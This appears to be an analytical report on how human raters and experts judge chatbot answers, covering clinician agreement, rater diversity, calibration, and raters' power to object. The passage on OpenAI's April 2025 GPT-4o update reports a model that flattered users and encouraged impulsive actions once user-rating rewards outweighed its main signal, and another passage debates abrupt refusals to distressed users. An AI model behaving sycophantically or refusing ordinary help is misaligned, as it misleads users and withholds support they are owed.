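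OpenAI's own psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers about severe mental illness, suicide and emotional reliance on AI for its October 2025 report on sensitive conversations. They agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether an answer was desirable, which the company called fair.

That figure is hard to interpret because it is not corrected for chance. If half the answers were desirable, people who guessed "desirable" half the time would agree 50 percent of the time, and the clinicians' agreement would be 42 to 54 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If four in five were desirable, chance agreement would be 68 percent, and the clinicians' agreement would be only 9 to 28 percent of the way.

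OpenAI writes detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour and has outside experts review them. It is unclear from its report whether the clinicians applied those guides or their own professional standards when they rated answers, so the agreement rate could reflect either how they applied OpenAI's policy or what they themselves thought.

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues | OpenAI |
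|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 3 psychiatrists chosen for variety | 6 clinicians from one employer | Psychiatrists and psychologists from its network |
| Material | 360 single answers | 90 conversations | More than 1,800 answers |
| Judgement | Eight scores from 1 to 5 | 30 items, combined into five verdicts | Desirable or undesirable |
| How often two raters gave the same verdict | About 34% | 83% | 71–77% |
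| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.15 | 0.77 | No figure |

### What could explain the higher agreement

Clearer rules are the best-supported explanation. The VERA-MH form settled the question that divided the psychiatrists. Raters using it must mark a chatbot that does not disclose or repeat that it is an AI as "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", whatever they think of disclaimers. Bentley and colleagues also gave the form and the conversations to GPT-4o, without a training session. When they counted the model as an additional rater, alpha was 0.76, almost unchanged. Much of the shared standard must therefore have been in the written items, although the clinicians and the model could also have started with similar assumptions.

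Narrower questions probably helped as well. *RubricsTree* (2026), a method for testing health assistants, replaced broad scores with yes-or-no items. The intraclass correlation between an automated evaluator and a panel of six experts then rose from 0.291 to 0.876. This does not show that the experts would agree more with each other.

How much experts agree can depend as much on a question's subject as on its breadth. In *MATRI* (2026), which tested an assistant for maternal health, three medical professionals agreed moderately on whether answers were correct (weighted kappa 0.45) but hardly at all on how well the answers communicated (0.14). Yet the psychiatrists agreed no better on correctness than on empathy, so restricting experts to factual questions will not always produce agreement.

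There is less evidence that continuing calibration made the difference. Bentley and colleagues trained their clinicians beforehand, then checked agreement and gave general feedback after each set of 30 conversations. Alpha was already 0.81 after the first set and fell to 0.77 by the end. The training may have contributed to the high initial agreement, and the feedback may have prevented a larger decline, but the study had no comparison group without the training or without the feedback.

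The choice of raters could explain some of the gap. Jafari and colleagues looked for psychiatrists who differed, whereas the VERA-MH clinicians shared an employer and perhaps its habits for managing risk. Bentley and colleagues warn that this may have inflated agreement. Because Bentley and colleagues also work for Spring Health, a trial with outside clinicians would be more convincing.

Longer conversations may have helped too. The engagement psychiatrist said that rating a single answer meant imagining the person who would receive it, and that a colleague might imagine someone else. Raters can learn more about that person from twenty turns. But missing information explained little of the disagreement among HealthBench's physicians, so conversation length is unlikely to be the main cause.

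A detailed form can also produce larger disagreements. In VERA-MH the worst item determines the rating, so one tick can move a conversation from the top category to the bottom. In 27.5 percent of the disagreements between two clinicians, one chose "Best Practice" and the other "High Potential for Harm". Clinicians disagreed especially often on guiding users to human care, where the form combined crisis numbers, professional help, obstacles to seeking help and ways of coping.

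### What averaging does to the distress rule

We can apply the psychiatrists' outlooks to the two answers given to the man who no longer sees the point of going on. Answer A keeps the conversation open but gives no telephone number, while answer B says the model cannot discuss the subject and gives a number. Answer A is better under the company's policy. The scores below are invented, but each follows from what one of the psychiatrists said in the interviews.

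| Outlook | Answer A | Answer B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first | 4 | 5 | Neither does harm, and B gives him a number to call now |
| Engagement | 5 | 2 | B may make him close the chat |
| Cultural context | 2 | 3 | A never states its limits, while B at least admits one |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.33 | |

Two of the psychiatrists prefer B by one point and the third prefers A by three, so the average favours A by a third of a point, even though none of them sees the two as nearly tied. If the company asked them only to choose between A and B, B would win by two votes to one, and a reward model trained on such choices would learn to score B about 0.69 points higher. The psychiatrists' opinions are the same in both cases, so the company's method of combining them determines whether the model stays engaged or refuses.

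Similarly, in the real study, the safety-first psychiatrist gave an answer a 4 on boundaries and the cultural-context psychiatrist gave it a 2, which average to 3. The rubric describes a 3 as an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist had described the answer that way, but a model trained on the average would learn that the description applied.

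More raters would make the average steadier, but it would still be a compromise between incompatible standards. With an ICC of 0.087, a company would need about 32 similar psychiatrists per answer for the average to reach 0.75, the study's threshold for excellent reliability.

Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their outlook before they start rating, and that developers keep the ratings from each outlook separate. A crisis service could then rely on raters whose approach suits its callers. The developer of a general chatbot cannot do this so easily, because it does not know whether the next user will be curious about ways of coping or in immediate danger. Jafari and colleagues also suggest that wide disagreement should trigger human review or more cautious behaviour. "Cautious" would need a definition, because a company could interpret it as permission to give answer B.

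A company that already has a policy can ask a more direct question, such as "Which answer better keeps him engaged without giving information that helps self-harm?" All three psychiatrists could then choose A, even if two of them would have written the rule differently.

### When dissent shows that the rule is wrong

Defenders of expert raters can answer that a company should not want psychiatrists to set their judgement aside, because a rule may be mistaken or its meaning may have changed before it reached them. If the instructions say "refuse and give a hotline" and psychiatrists keep choosing an answer that does something else, they are disobeying the instructions but may be doing what the policy's writers intended.

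The policy may also defer to the profession. A rule to follow good clinical practice is an example of what Coyne calls nested content, so a psychiatrist who uses her own judgement is doing what the company asked. But Jafari and colleagues' results suggest that good practice does not always determine one answer, so even this rule may leave the company to choose between clinical outlooks.

Röttger and colleagues attribute disagreement in projects that enforce a rule either to raters misapplying the guidelines or to the guidelines being inadequate. A rater may also understand a clear rule and reject it. A single score cannot distinguish these cases. A company could separate them by asking raters which of two answers better follows the rule and which they would choose themselves. It could then compare both replies with the choice made by the people who wrote the rule.

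| Which answer the rater thinks the rule favours | Which answer the rater would choose | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' choice | The authors' choice | The rule works for this case |
| The authors' choice | The other answer | The rater understands the rule and disagrees with it |
| The other answer | The authors' choice | The rater misread the rule or it is badly worded, but the rater's own judgement matches its intent |
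| The other answer | The other answer | Unclear until someone explains the rule and asks again |

If the psychiatrists had answered both questions about disclaimers, it would be clear whether they read the rubric differently or wanted different things from a chatbot.

Two more checks would make the diagnosis more reliable. Showing raters some pairs again after a few weeks would identify slips, because people are unlikely to repeat them consistently. Explaining the rule should correct a misreading but leave a real objection in place, unless the rater gives in to please the client, so the company should repeat both questions after the explanation.

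Even a well-informed objection may be wrong. The safety-first psychiatrist thought it unfair to hold AI to a very high standard when psychiatrists predict suicide little better than chance, and a meta-analysis that Jafari and colleagues cite supports that low estimate of clinical prediction. An objection carries more weight when experts with different outlooks raise it independently and give a reason the company can test. To test whether abrupt refusals make people in distress leave, for example, the company could compare what users do after abrupt refusals and after other answers. Such a test would not settle whether a chatbot must always state that it is not a professional, so the policy's writers would have to decide that and write it down.

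## The case for large and varied pools

People who favour large and varied pools argue that a group of raters chosen for agreement misses things the company needs to know, however skilled its members are. A company might assemble such a group after psychiatrists disagree about how to apply a rule. It could hire people with similar training, calibrate them on the same examples and drop those who still diverge.

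Suppose answer B gives the man in distress, who lives in Malaysia, a telephone number that works only from the United States. An American crisis counsellor who knows the number may readily approve the answer, and nine of her colleagues may do the same. A Malaysian rater with no clinical training would probably see at once that he cannot call it.

The example supports the argument that varied raters notice different harms. Advocates of broad pools also argue that they show what the public thinks and give a company's decisions legitimacy. These purposes require different pools. Coyne distinguishes a diverse pool, which contains a wide range of people, from a representative one, which roughly matches the make-up of the population. A company that wants to notice harms needs a diverse pool, and may over-represent small groups. A company that wants to measure public opinion needs a representative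 one. A company that wants legitimacy must also agree to be bound by what the pool decides.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, though it told them that lying isn't helpful. The workers chatted with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. In one task they picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the other they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer, so that the researchers could train against it.

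One reason was that Anthropic's researchers were testing a training method and did not want to prescribe values. They also thought human feedback was most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. And they hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller dataset with more checking. OpenAI selected raters partly by their agreement with its researchers, whereas Anthropic looked for workers who wrote well and had varied conversations, guessing that they would also judge answers well.

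Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 pairs of answers. The two groups agreed about 63 percent of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with OpenAI's results. Since guessing would produce 50 percent, this is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The researchers suspected that the sample was unusually hard for their models to predict, so the figure may understate agreement on the full dataset.

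Low agreement with the researchers is not a failure in itself if the company wants independent judgement. But the rate doesn't show whether workers were judging independently or carelessly, and some of their choices were plainly mistakes. For example, they often preferred answers with broken web links.

The crowd was also narrower than the method suggests. Anthropic began with US-based workers who held a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, and when it reviewed their work, it found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80 percent of the data. It had tried workers from other countries, but their data looked considerably worse in informal spot checks. The project is therefore weak evidence about what a large and varied pool can achieve. Later that year, for *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic still used people's comparisons for helpfulness, but for harmlessness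 it used feedback from a model applying principles the researchers had chosen.

### Harms that a majority misses

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, sought similar numbers of US raters from several age and ethnic groups to judge chatbot safety. Every rater judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" meant the rater had judged the conversation unsafe.

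In-house specialists who write rater guidelines also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 34 percent of them. The specialists judged 30 percent of the conversations unsafe when the crowd judged them safe, and only 4 percent safe when the crowd judged them unsafe. The crowd's majority was wrong in these cases if the raters' job was to apply the company's standard, but if it was to show what the public thinks, theLabels from the specialists failed to match the views of these members of the public.

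On these figures the specialists noticed more harm than the crowd did, but this is weak evidence against variety because the crowd's verdict was decided by majority vote. A majority vote will nearly always miss a harm that only one group recognises. About a third of all the individual ratings were "unsafe", and a conversation that 40 of the 104 raters flagged could still count as safe.

If one person in ten would recognise a particular harm, a randomly drawn pool of three raters has a 27 percent chance of including at least one such person, and a pool of 30 has a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9^n for n raters). A majority of the 30 would still almost certainly miss the harm. The company cannot reject every answer that anyone flags, either. If each rater independently raises a false alarm on 5 percent of harmless answers, a pool of 30 will flag about 79 percent of harmless answers at least once.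 To benefit from variety, the company has to ask raters what they noticed and have someone check it. The Malaysian rater's objection, for example, can be verified without a vote in a minute.

The effect of demographics is less clear. In DICES, White raters agreed with each other more than other groups did on two measures, and multiracial raters agreed less. On another measure, Latine raters agreed most. These results describe how uniform each group's opinions were, so they don't establish that one group saw more danger than another. Aroyo and colleagues cite more direct evidence from earlier research, in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged the toxicity of comments differently from raters in neither group.

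*PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of harm ratings by people in the United States, also supports using large and varied pools. The ratings depended on both the prompt and the person, and the researchers predicted them more accurately by modelling individuals than by assuming a consensus.

### Why 30 similar raters may count as three

Adding raters helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose each rater's score contains a random error with variance s², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r. The average of n scores then has an error variance of

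s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m fully independent raters, the error variance would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters to which the pool is equivalent:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The correlations in this table are illustrative.

| Raters | Effective number at r = 0.05 | Effective number at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 3.1 |
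| 300 | 18.8 | 3.3 |

If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a company that increases its pool from 30 to 300 people gains almost nothing, because the effective number of independent raters can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Thirty raters whose errors are nearly independent are far more useful than 300 who tend to make the same mistakes. People with the same profession, employer and training session plausibly have more errors in common than strangers do, though the size of the difference would need measuring.

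Agreement among raters is harmful only when it comes from correlated errors. A company can distinguish this from correct agreement only by comparing the ratings with a reference it trusts, and a vendor's own gold labels may contain the same error.

The formula does not always favour varied pools, because calibration can make raters' errors smaller as well as more alike. Suppose calibration cuts each rater's error variance to a quarter but leaves a correlation of 0.3 between raters' errors. The average rating from 30 calibrated raters would then be about as accurate as the average from 30 uncalibrated raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.05. Whether calibration is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces each rater's error and how much it increases the correlation between them.

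### Preferences across countries

When a company wants to know what people prefer, differences between raters are part of the answer. The argument so far has assumed instead that there is a right answer, which raters can miss. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to chatbots about subjects of their own choosing, including values and controversies. Participants scored answers from up to four models to their opening message on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what a good answer was.

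The ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, a Mistral model rose seven places in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States. Some of this may be chance, since even randomly drawn groups of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings. People in different places also raised somewhat different subjects.

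The researchers then simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of 10 to 100 people from a sample that roughly matched the US population, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how much the whole sample liked the choice. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others liked less. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the whole sample than mixed groups of 100 did.

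Groups of 100 white participants appeared to make slightly better choices for the sample as a whole than mixed groups did, but those choices left non-white participants worse off. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would have seen an improvement. The simulation restricted groups by sex, race and age, not by profession, so it does not show whether a pool of doctors or lawyers would have a similar effect.

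When the most popular model in the US sample appeared beside three others, participants rated it highest at most 45 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if they had picked at random. Because no model was most people's first choice, a single reward model trained on everyone's choices would have to go against many participants' preferences.

Popular preferences can also conflict with expert advice. PRISM participants gave lower scores to answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and even lower scores to refusals. The psychiatrist who wanted chatbots to state explicitly that they were AI would have scored many of those disclaimers higher. Kirk and colleagues warn that people sometimes want things that are bad for them, and give human-like chatbots as an example. A company that learns its users dislike disclaimers still has to decide whether disclaimers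 protect them.

The results are a limited guide to world opinion. All participants spoke English and worked through an online research platform, and the sample was disproportionately White, Western and educated. They also rated models from 2023, whose answers were about 50 words long.

### How removing raters changes the verdict

Even an ordinary quality check can change whose opinion prevails. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reanalysed the PluriHarms ratings, in which people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores, and treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency.

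The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher, on average, so removing the inconsistent raters made the pool stricter. The paper reports that removing them reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

The 18.6 percent figure may combine two results. An appendix describes simulated panels of five raters, in which verdicts flipped on 17 prompts when only the consistent raters voted and on 11 when only the inconsistent ones did. Together that makes 28, or 18.6 percent of about 150 prompts. If the researchers calculated the figure this way, removing inconsistent raters alone flipped the verdict on about 11 percent of prompts, which is still a large effect for a step that a data team might regard as routine cleaning.

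Some of the variation was clearly noise, and a company would gain nothing by preserving it for the sake of diversity. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words. A PRISM participant rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

But a rater's scores can also vary within a theme because the rater is reading carefully. In one PluriHarms prompt, the user asks which household items people misuse for self-injury and explains that the aim is to avoid the risks. In another, the user asks about such objects without giving that reason. A rater who takes the stated purpose into account will look less consistent than one who scores every mention of self-injury as dangerous. If a company applied a similar filter to ratings of answers about suicide, it might keep the raters who favour refusing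 to discuss the subject at all and lose those who would choose answer A.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, sex, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in raters' consistency. A company could therefore remove inconsistent raters and get different verdicts with little change in the pool's demographic breakdown. The study did not test whether a model trained on the filtered ratings would behave better.

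### Who works for expert platforms

Expert platforms select people more heavily before anyone rates an answer. They mostly advertise headcounts by education and occupation, such as graduates at Scale and developers at Turing. These pools are very large, but they exclude most adults by design, and the headcounts do not show which countries people live in, what languages they speak or how old they are.

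Bilingual experts were at the bottom of Mercor's advertised pay range in January 2026. The low rate may reflect wages in the countries where bilingual raters live, and it may also mean that clients place the least value on knowledge that would help them notice problems outside the English-speaking world.

Even a full breakdown of a platform's members wouldn't show who produced a particular set of ratings, because a few people may supply most of them, as they did for Anthropic in 2022. To judge a dataset's breadth, an outsider would need to know the raters' countries, first languages, education and ages, and how many ratings each person supplied. Without those details, a policy on political or religious questions could reflect the views of 20 prolific graduates in one country without an outsider being able to tell, however many members the platform has.

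### What would make a pool legitimate

Better information about the raters would help establish whether they resemble the public, but resemblance alone gives them no authority. Bai and colleagues accepted that researchers should not decide alone how AI systems behave. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a dataset of preferences, with a governance structure that gave more of society a say. Anthropic's crowdworkers and the DICES and PRISM participants only supplied data, and the companies that used it could ignore whatever they disliked.

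This kind of public authority matters more for some questions than for others. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The question has a factual answer, but he thinks the decision to refuse raises a question of democratic legitimacy that a company should not settle alone.

Giving raters authority also gives the company a way to deflect blame. If it follows a citizens' panel and the model then harms someone, it can claim that the public made the decision. Coyne thinks there may be good reason to keep responsibility with the developer, so that someone remains answerable. A company that wants both legitimacy and accountability would have to state in advance which decisions the panel makes and who answers for the results.

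### Whether public views belong in the policy instead

Defenders of small, closely trained pools can accept much of this and still reject varied raters, by arguing that the public should help write the policy and raters should then apply it. Once a policy requires the model to stay engaged with a person in distress, a rater who prefers refusals is making an error, whatever their group. Coyne agrees that worries about representation are misplaced if raters only extend the designers' judgement. On that view, a company should expect its raters to resemble the people who wrote the rules.

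OpenAI has sought public input while writing its behaviour policy. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI then surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its *Model Spec*. It found that they largely agreed with the policy, which it changed in response to some of the disagreements. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this work as one way to keep people in control of how AI behaves.

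The survey shows that a company can collect public views without asking its raters to represent anyone. The company can also revise a rule once, in public, instead of leaving thousands of raters to each apply their own version of it. This is a considerable advantage over Anthropic's 2022 design, in which the workers' idea of "harmless" was visible only in their choices.

Even a survey of this size may detect only large differences between countries. If 1,000 people were a random sample, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about 3 percentage points. If they came in equal numbers from 20 countries, the margin within each country would be about 14 points. OpenAI decided which disagreements should change the policy, so in Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public preferences but did not exercise authority.

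People may also accept the same wording but disagree about what it requires, as happened in Röttger and colleagues' experiment among people given only a short definition of hate speech. Members of the public might all endorse "support people in distress" but split between answers A and B. A company that wants public views on the distress rule should therefore show people pairs of answers as well as the wording, and add their verdicts to the policy as examples.

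The argument that varied raters notice different harms holds up against this reply better than the other two, because raters need local knowledge even to apply a rule they had no part in writing. If the policy requires a crisis number that the user can call, only someone who knows which numbers work in Malaysia can judge whether answer B complies. Raters also need local knowledge to recognise slang for a method of self-harm, or a joke that an outsider would take literally. A company that insists on one interpretation of the rule may therefore still need raters from many places to recognise when an answer breaks it.

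## Whether raters can tell a company that its policy is wrong

A rater who knows which crisis numbers work in Malaysia can tell a company that an answer breaks its rule. She will find it harder to say that the rule itself is bad, because the company pays her to apply it. She must be able to disagree without losing her work. If she works through a supplier, the supplier may also need the freedom to displease its client. These two kinds of independence do not always go together. A supplier with a dozen clients may still dismiss any rater who complains, while an employee of the AI company may argue with the policy team every week.

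### How control over raters affects objections

Several practices that help raters apply a policy faithfully can also discourage them from questioning it.

| Practice | How it helps raters apply the policy | How it can suppress objections |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Raters have time to learn the rules and can ask company staff about them | A rater's whole income may come from the company that wrote the rule |
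| Selection by agreement | Raters already judge much as the policy's authors do | People who would object never join |
| Gold labels | The company catches misreadings early | A rater who acts on an objection gets a lower score |
| Confidentiality terms | The company can show raters its real rules and hardest cases | Raters cannot ask outside colleagues whether a rule is sound, or tell the public about it |

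The way a company selects raters can hide disagreement with its policy. Suppose 40 percent of applicants think a rule is wrong, and a screening test accepts 80 percent of the applicants who support the rule but only 20 percent of those who oppose it. Opponents will then make up about 14 percent of hires. If the company later drops half of them for failing gold labels, and drops nobody else, their share falls to about 8 percent. A manager who then surveyed the team would conclude that few people object to the rule.

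Gold labels don't necessarily have this effect, because a rater who dislikes a rule can still apply it correctly. The problem arises when raters can object only through their labels. If the instructions are "refuse and give a hotline" and a psychologist chooses answer A in protest, her choice looks the same as a mistake.

### The instructions to xAI's tutors

xAI employs many of its raters directly, so its tutors are a useful test of what a short chain conveys. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, published in February 2025, drew on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. New tutors had to read a training document on how to spot bias in the answers of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Its ten principles included "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge". xAI also told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and wanted Grok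 to avoid what it called "social phobias", such as racism and antisemitism, unless a user brought them up.

The document included sample answers with a verdict and an explanation for each. When asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people, Grok answered yes, then added that racism is often systemic and that its consequences for white people may differ. xAI marked this as a violation because the answer should have remained "a hard yes". It also marked down a list of government measures at the US border for leaving out the government's critics. It called an answer that described the "one-drop rule" (the doctrine that a single African ancestor makes a person black) as antiquated and simplistic "a shining example of what Grok should be".

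This is a good way to calibrate tutors, because they saw real answers and learned the reasons for each verdict. The examples also defined the policy more than the principles did, since a tutor could hardly work out from "be unbiased" that an answer about the border needed more context and an answer about racism needed less. But the method would work equally well for any policy, so a company that passes its intent on faithfully will also pass on a political position that many people reject.

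Four workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to heavily favour right-wing beliefs. One of them had the impression that xAI had designed it to filter out people with left-leaning views, but no hiring figures support this. A colleague who had worked in the industry before called it "very normal work". The staff asked for anonymity to avoid reprisals. It is unclear whether any of them had raised their objections with the people who wrote the document.

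xAI did not respond to Business Insider. In its defence, the document also told tutors that Grok should not impose opinions that confirm or deny a user's bias, and Musk has openly presented Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considers "woke". Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute pointed out that little is known about how companies like OpenAI and Meta train their chatbots on polarising subjects. xAI may therefore look unusual partly because its instructions leaked. Mittelstadt did say, however, that he would be surprised if other large companies told their raters to be open to conspiracy theories.

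The company did answer a related complaint that month. Grok had been instructed to block search results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). That instruction went directly to the chatbot, not through the tutors, so the reply does not explain the tutors' training document.

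Outsiders can also test a chatbot's answers without seeing any instructions. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. By July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, according to FlowingData's (2025) summary. Most of the leftward shifts were on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, which would be surprising if the tutors' document had determined the answers. Such tests can show that a model has changed, but not whether raters, a new standing instruction or something else changed it.

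### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt "slightly off"

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, although insiders had voiced unease before the launch. The update made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

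During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal carries 80 percent of the weight and user ratings carry the rest, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points, but if the main signal's weight falls to 60 percent, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

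Before the launch, experienced model designers who knew the *Model Spec* well talked to the new version. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's formal evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and user trials over the testers.

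These testers had noticed, without quite naming it, that the model was departing from the company's policy, because the *Model Spec* already discouraged sycophancy. They were not challenging the policy itself. They were also designers checking a finished model, in a stronger position than most raters, and although they could voice their doubts, those doubts carried too little weight.

OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, and good test results should have reassured it only about faults the tests could detect. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of faulty updates and 15 percent of sound ones. Their unease raises the chance of a fault from 10 to 31 percent. If faulty updates pass the other tests as often as sound ones do, a pass leaves that chance at 31 percent. If the update also passed a relevant test,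 one that 20 percent of faulty updates and 90 percent of sound ones pass, the chance would fall to 9 percent.

OpenAI's decision was still understandable. On the same assumptions, if a company cancelled every update that made testers uneasy, about seven in ten of the cancelled updates would be sound. It would do better to delay those updates, ask the testers what bothers them and build a test for it.

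### Who can object, and whether outsiders find out

Employees seem best placed to object as a group. *xAI workers balked over training request to help “give Grok a face”* (Belanger, 2025) reports that dozens of xAI staff expressed concerns, and many refused or objected, when the company asked them to record their facial expressions to train Grok. At Meta, which had moved about 6,500 staff into a unit that produces training data, one employee took over a company-wide livestream to insult an executive, according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026). The Free Press Journal reports that staff had been told to join the unit or quit. Meta later relaxed the arrangement, according to the newsletter The State of AI.

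Both protests were about what the companies required of their staff, not about rules for a chatbot's behaviour. They show that employees can make themselves heard, but someone who objects alone to a safety decision may be more exposed to retaliation. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

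Contractors on expert platforms have less protection. Outlier, Scale's platform for expert raters, reserves the right to close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale, found the same wording in the 2021 terms of Remotasks, Scale's platform for crowd work. Doctors on Outlier may earn far more than people who labelled street scenes on Remotasks, but Scale can dismiss them just as easily.

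Bianet reports that, even without a dispute, contractors worried that one poorly rated task or missed midnight update would end their work. Katya, the Mercor contractor whose projects kept stopping, asked for a pseudonym because she feared retaliation, as did most of the workers in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature 凤凰网 carried in Chinese. Mercor did not tell her who the client was, so she could not have taken an objection to the policy's authors or told a reporter whose rule she objected to.

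Crowd workers may lose even the supervisor they would complain to. Scale closed Remotasks in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. It said it had given three weeks' notice, then admitted that the Kenyan workers had never received it. The crowd vendor Sama, which once worked for Meta and OpenAI, is now liquidating (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

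| Rater | Where an objection can go | Main risk to the rater | How outsiders have learned of disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Managers, internal chat, staff meetings | Dismissal or reassignment | Leaked documents and messages; a former engineer's lawsuit |
| Platform contractor | A team lead, if one answers | Removal without notice | Anonymous interviews; lawsuits; privacy complaints |
| Crowd worker | A supervisor at the vendor | Loss of the account or the contract | Researchers' interviews; lawsuits |

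Outsiders can learn more from legal disputes about how suppliers treat raters than about what raters think of the rules. Scale and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million over claims of unpaid wages and expenses in California while denying breaking the law, but by November 17, 2026 the judge had not given final approval. A suit in Texas accuses Mercor of misclassifying lawyers, doctors and engineers as independent contractors. European privacy groups have filed five complaints about tracking and biometric checks on Outlier, according to Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français*. Scale rejects the complaints as unfounded. These cases give raters no way to contest an instruction they think will hurt users.

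### Suppliers with rival clients

After Meta bought its stake in Scale, rivals that used Scale were sending their rating instructions to a firm nearly half owned by a competitor. These instructions can reveal what a company finds difficult and how it plans to fix it. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI reportedly left, but Clubic's 2026 report lists all of them except Microsoft as clients of Scale's Outlier platform, along with Anthropic and Meta. The stake damaged confidence in Scale but apparently did not drive its largest customers away for good. The departures also do not prove that Meta ever saw a rival's instructions.

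Mercor has no such owner, but it gets about 91 percent of its revenue from model developers. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab among its top customers. If these five provided all of that money in equal shares, each would account for about 18 percent of Mercor's revenue. The real shares are probably less even, in which case the largest client would account for more. A supplier that depends this much on a few clients has little reason to pass on a complaint from its raters if the client might take it as a sign of trouble.

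But Mercor can evidently survive losing a client. 茄子 relayed that Meta paused its work with Mercor around the start of April 2026 and had not resumed it by late July. According to Bianet, Mercor's annualised revenue still rose from $760 million to about $2 billion in the four months to June. A supplier with several rival clients therefore has some freedom from each of them, though not from interests they share, such as keeping their rules secret.

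Mercor told investors that model developers would provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to start-ups and large companies outside AI. The forecast comes from fundraising material and may be optimistic. Even if it is right, most people who rate answers against a chatbot's behaviour policy will still work for model developers, because banks and retailers need other kinds of work.

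### What the Mercor breach exposed

Meta paused its work because of a security breach at Mercor. In late March 2026, hackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI services. They were available for only about 40 minutes, but thousands of companies were affected, including Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that about four terabytes of Mercor's data were exposed. According to court filings and the hackers, the data included source code, recorded interviews and identity documents. The names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people may also have leaked.

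The more worrying possibility for the AI companies was that the hackers had obtained labelling protocols and data-selection criteria, which can show how a company turns a rule into ratings. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. Bianet adds that the breach exposed screenshots of workers' computers. If a worker had a client's instructions open when the monitoring software took a screenshot, hackers could also have stolen them that way.

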